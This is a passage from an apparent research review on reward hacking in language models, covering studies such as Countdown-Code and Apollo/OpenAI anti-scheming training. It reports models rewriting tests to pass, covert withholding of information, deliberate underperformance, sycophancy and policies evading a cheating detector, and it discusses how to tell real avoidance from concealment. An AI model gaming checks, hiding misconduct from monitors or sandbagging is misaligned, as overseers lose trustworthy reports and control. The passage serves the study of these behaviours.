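- safety training on a varied set of situations
- *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that it may exploit the flaw and leaves that instruction out afterwards

Only the first targets the hacking itself. Inoculation prompting permits hacking during training and is meant to limit what else the model learns from it.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) only partly reproduced the wider effects in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used open models and open environments with three known exploits. In their main experiment without hints in the prompt, they first taught the models about the exploits through synthetic documents. Both versions of Olmo 3 then learned to hack, and their average misalignment across six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a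 single test. Two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models never learned to hack in this setup. Inoculation prompting gave less clear results than in Anthropic's study, and in two of the tests the most misaligned models were ones trained with it.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, in a more varied set of environments without such documents. Both learned to hack but showed essentially no other misalignment. Their hacking carried over to some new environments but not others. In unfamiliar ones, they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the models learned particular tricks rather than a general drive to maximise reward.

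If models learn each hack separately, they may learn to avoid hacks the same way. Training a policy to leave one test file alone might then have no effect on whether it tampers with other sensors.

Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added an emphatic ban on reward hacking but kept rewarding the hacks. The hacking rate fell briefly, then rose again. A clearer instruction worked in Ghosh's billing-key experiment, but those agents earned nothing extra by breaking the rule.

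### Kinds of tampering left out of the penalty

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether penalties teach general avoidance. A model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. One file states the problem and another contains the test. Instead of solving the problem, the model can change the target or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The intended reward is easy to compute because a program can check the arithmetic.

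Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then amplified this behavior until the model cheated in 96% of cases, almost always by rewriting the test. Several other models trained the same way also learned to cheat.

Next, the researchers reduced the reward for tampering from 1 to 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. An honest failure received 0, so honest work had a higher expected reward only if the model could solve more than 75%, 50% or 25% of the problems, respectively. In this environment, a program can detect every case of tampering by comparing the files before and after. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better. The model also kept improving at the real task. Instructions not to edit the tests suppressed hacking faster, but the strictest version reduced success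 at the real task to zero.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models ordinary programming problems from two other benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. Cheating there meant writing the answers to visible tests into the code, which the penalty had never covered. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated was as follows:

| Benchmark | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
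|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38% | 15% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 14% | 3% |

Before this training, the model had cheated on 3% of its passing solutions on HumanEval. The penalty therefore removed about two thirds of the increase. This shows that the penalty's effect extended beyond the files the detector watched, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to avoid cheating. The penalised model also had less practice at successful tampering, which alone could explain its lower rate. If the penalty had taught the model a general aversion to cheating, the rate might have fallen to 3% or lower.

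In the original task, removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked better than any penalty. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems. This supports preventing hacking rather than training it away when designers can check their data in advance.

Transfer between less similar kinds of gaming was weaker in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), which uses a detector called the Auditor to reduce reward hacking. With an Auditor trained only on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the rate at which models gamed coding tasks fell from 61.3% to 48.2%. Detection transferred fairly well between sycophancy and a bias towards long answers, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but AUROCs were only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and code gaming. Training a model to game code also raised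 its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, though the training did not reward sycophancy.

Designers could keep extending the penalty to cover newly discovered tricks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that does this while a model trains on counselling or creative writing. With this method, training could continue for longer before hacking spoiled it, and the responses were better. Retraining the reward model on the same tricks didn't prevent hacking, and its accuracy on its test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. But the method penalizes a trick only after the policy has begun to use it. The method resembles the first phase of Yudkowsky's scheme without the second, because the designers never stop supplying Q.

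### Covert behaviour across 26 evaluations

*Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports the largest drop in unwanted behaviour outside the trained cases. The behaviour was covert action, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. This is close to sensor tampering when people judge an agent's work by its own report.

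The researchers taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written set of rules against scheming before they acted. The training covered only one type of covert behaviour, but the researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations:

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentioned being tested, before | Mentioned being tested, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
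| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Part of the improvement probably came from models recognising the tests. Inserting a remark such as "This might be an alignment test" into a model's reasoning, or removing one, changed the rate of covert actions. But o3 mentioned being tested in only 4.5% of cases after training, while its covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, so stated awareness can't account for most of the drop. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, which these figures don't measure.

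Anti-scheming training suppressed most of the sabotage by a version of o4-mini that was trained to sabotage another model covertly, but a further search still found cases. In another evaluation, o4-mini deliberately underperformed in none of 600 samples after anti-scheming training, but in 14 of 600 after later training on capabilities. A policy that has learned to avoid tampering may need testing again whenever its training continues.

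### Avoidance, narrow avoidance and concealment

Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* recommends that any training against scheming should work in situations far from the training cases, hold up when a model realises it is being tested, and overcome misaligned goals that the model already has. These requirements matter because a fall in detected misbehaviour can have several causes. A policy might now avoid tampering with any sensor, avoid only the cases it trained on, or tamper where the detector won't notice. Different checks separate these outcomes:

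| Check | Avoids tampering in general | Avoids only the trained cases | Conceals tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training detector, familiar kinds of tampering | Few alarms | Few alarms | Few alarms |
| True outcome, familiar kinds | Little tampering | Little tampering | Tampering continues |
| True outcome, new kinds | Little tampering | Tampering returns | Depends on what the policy has learned about detectors |

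Wong, Jiang, Khalifa and their respective colleagues could all distinguish concealment from avoidance in the training environment because they could check the code without relying on the monitor. Designers who can't observe the true outcome could use a second detector that plays no part in training, but only if its mistakes differ from those of the detector used in training. When Jiang and colleagues used a simple text classifier to penalize cheating, the policy learned to evade it and cheating returned, but a monitor of the model's internal state that wasn't used in training still flagged 96% of the cheats. In one experiment by Wong and colleagues, however, training against a language-model judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%.

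Only tests on new kinds of tampering can show whether a policy avoids tampering in general or just the kinds it was trained against. Anthropic's 2024 experiment, *Countdown-Code* and the study of covert actions all include behaviour that the training didn't directly target, and all three found partial transfer. *Countdown-Code* measures this most clearly but includes only one new kind of cheating. The study of covert actions includes a much wider range of behaviour, but the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested.

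A larger version could use the environment from EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which contains about 750 coding problems covering 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has one grader that the exploit fools and a secure grader that reveals the true result. So far, EleutherAI has used the problems to test whether models that learn some kinds of exploit go on to use others. After training on examples of 13 kinds, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of cases involving the other 13 without being asked to, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. Avoidance may likewise generalize more readily in some model families than in others.

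The same split could test avoidance if researchers penalised 13 kinds of exploit and offered the other 13 without a penalty. Some doubt would remain even if the policy used none of the unpenalised kinds. A policy that would still use 20% of all kinds of exploit would have a 0.8¹³ chance, or about 5%, of using none of 13 chosen at random. The policy would also need to keep improving at the real task as it gained new actions, as Yudkowsky's first condition requires.

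Researchers could address Yudkowsky's doubt about what the agent cares about by having someone else tamper with the sensor. In the apricot example, another person might hold the button down while the plate is empty. An agent that had learned only to avoid its own interference would have no reason to serve another apricot, because it would get the reward anyway.
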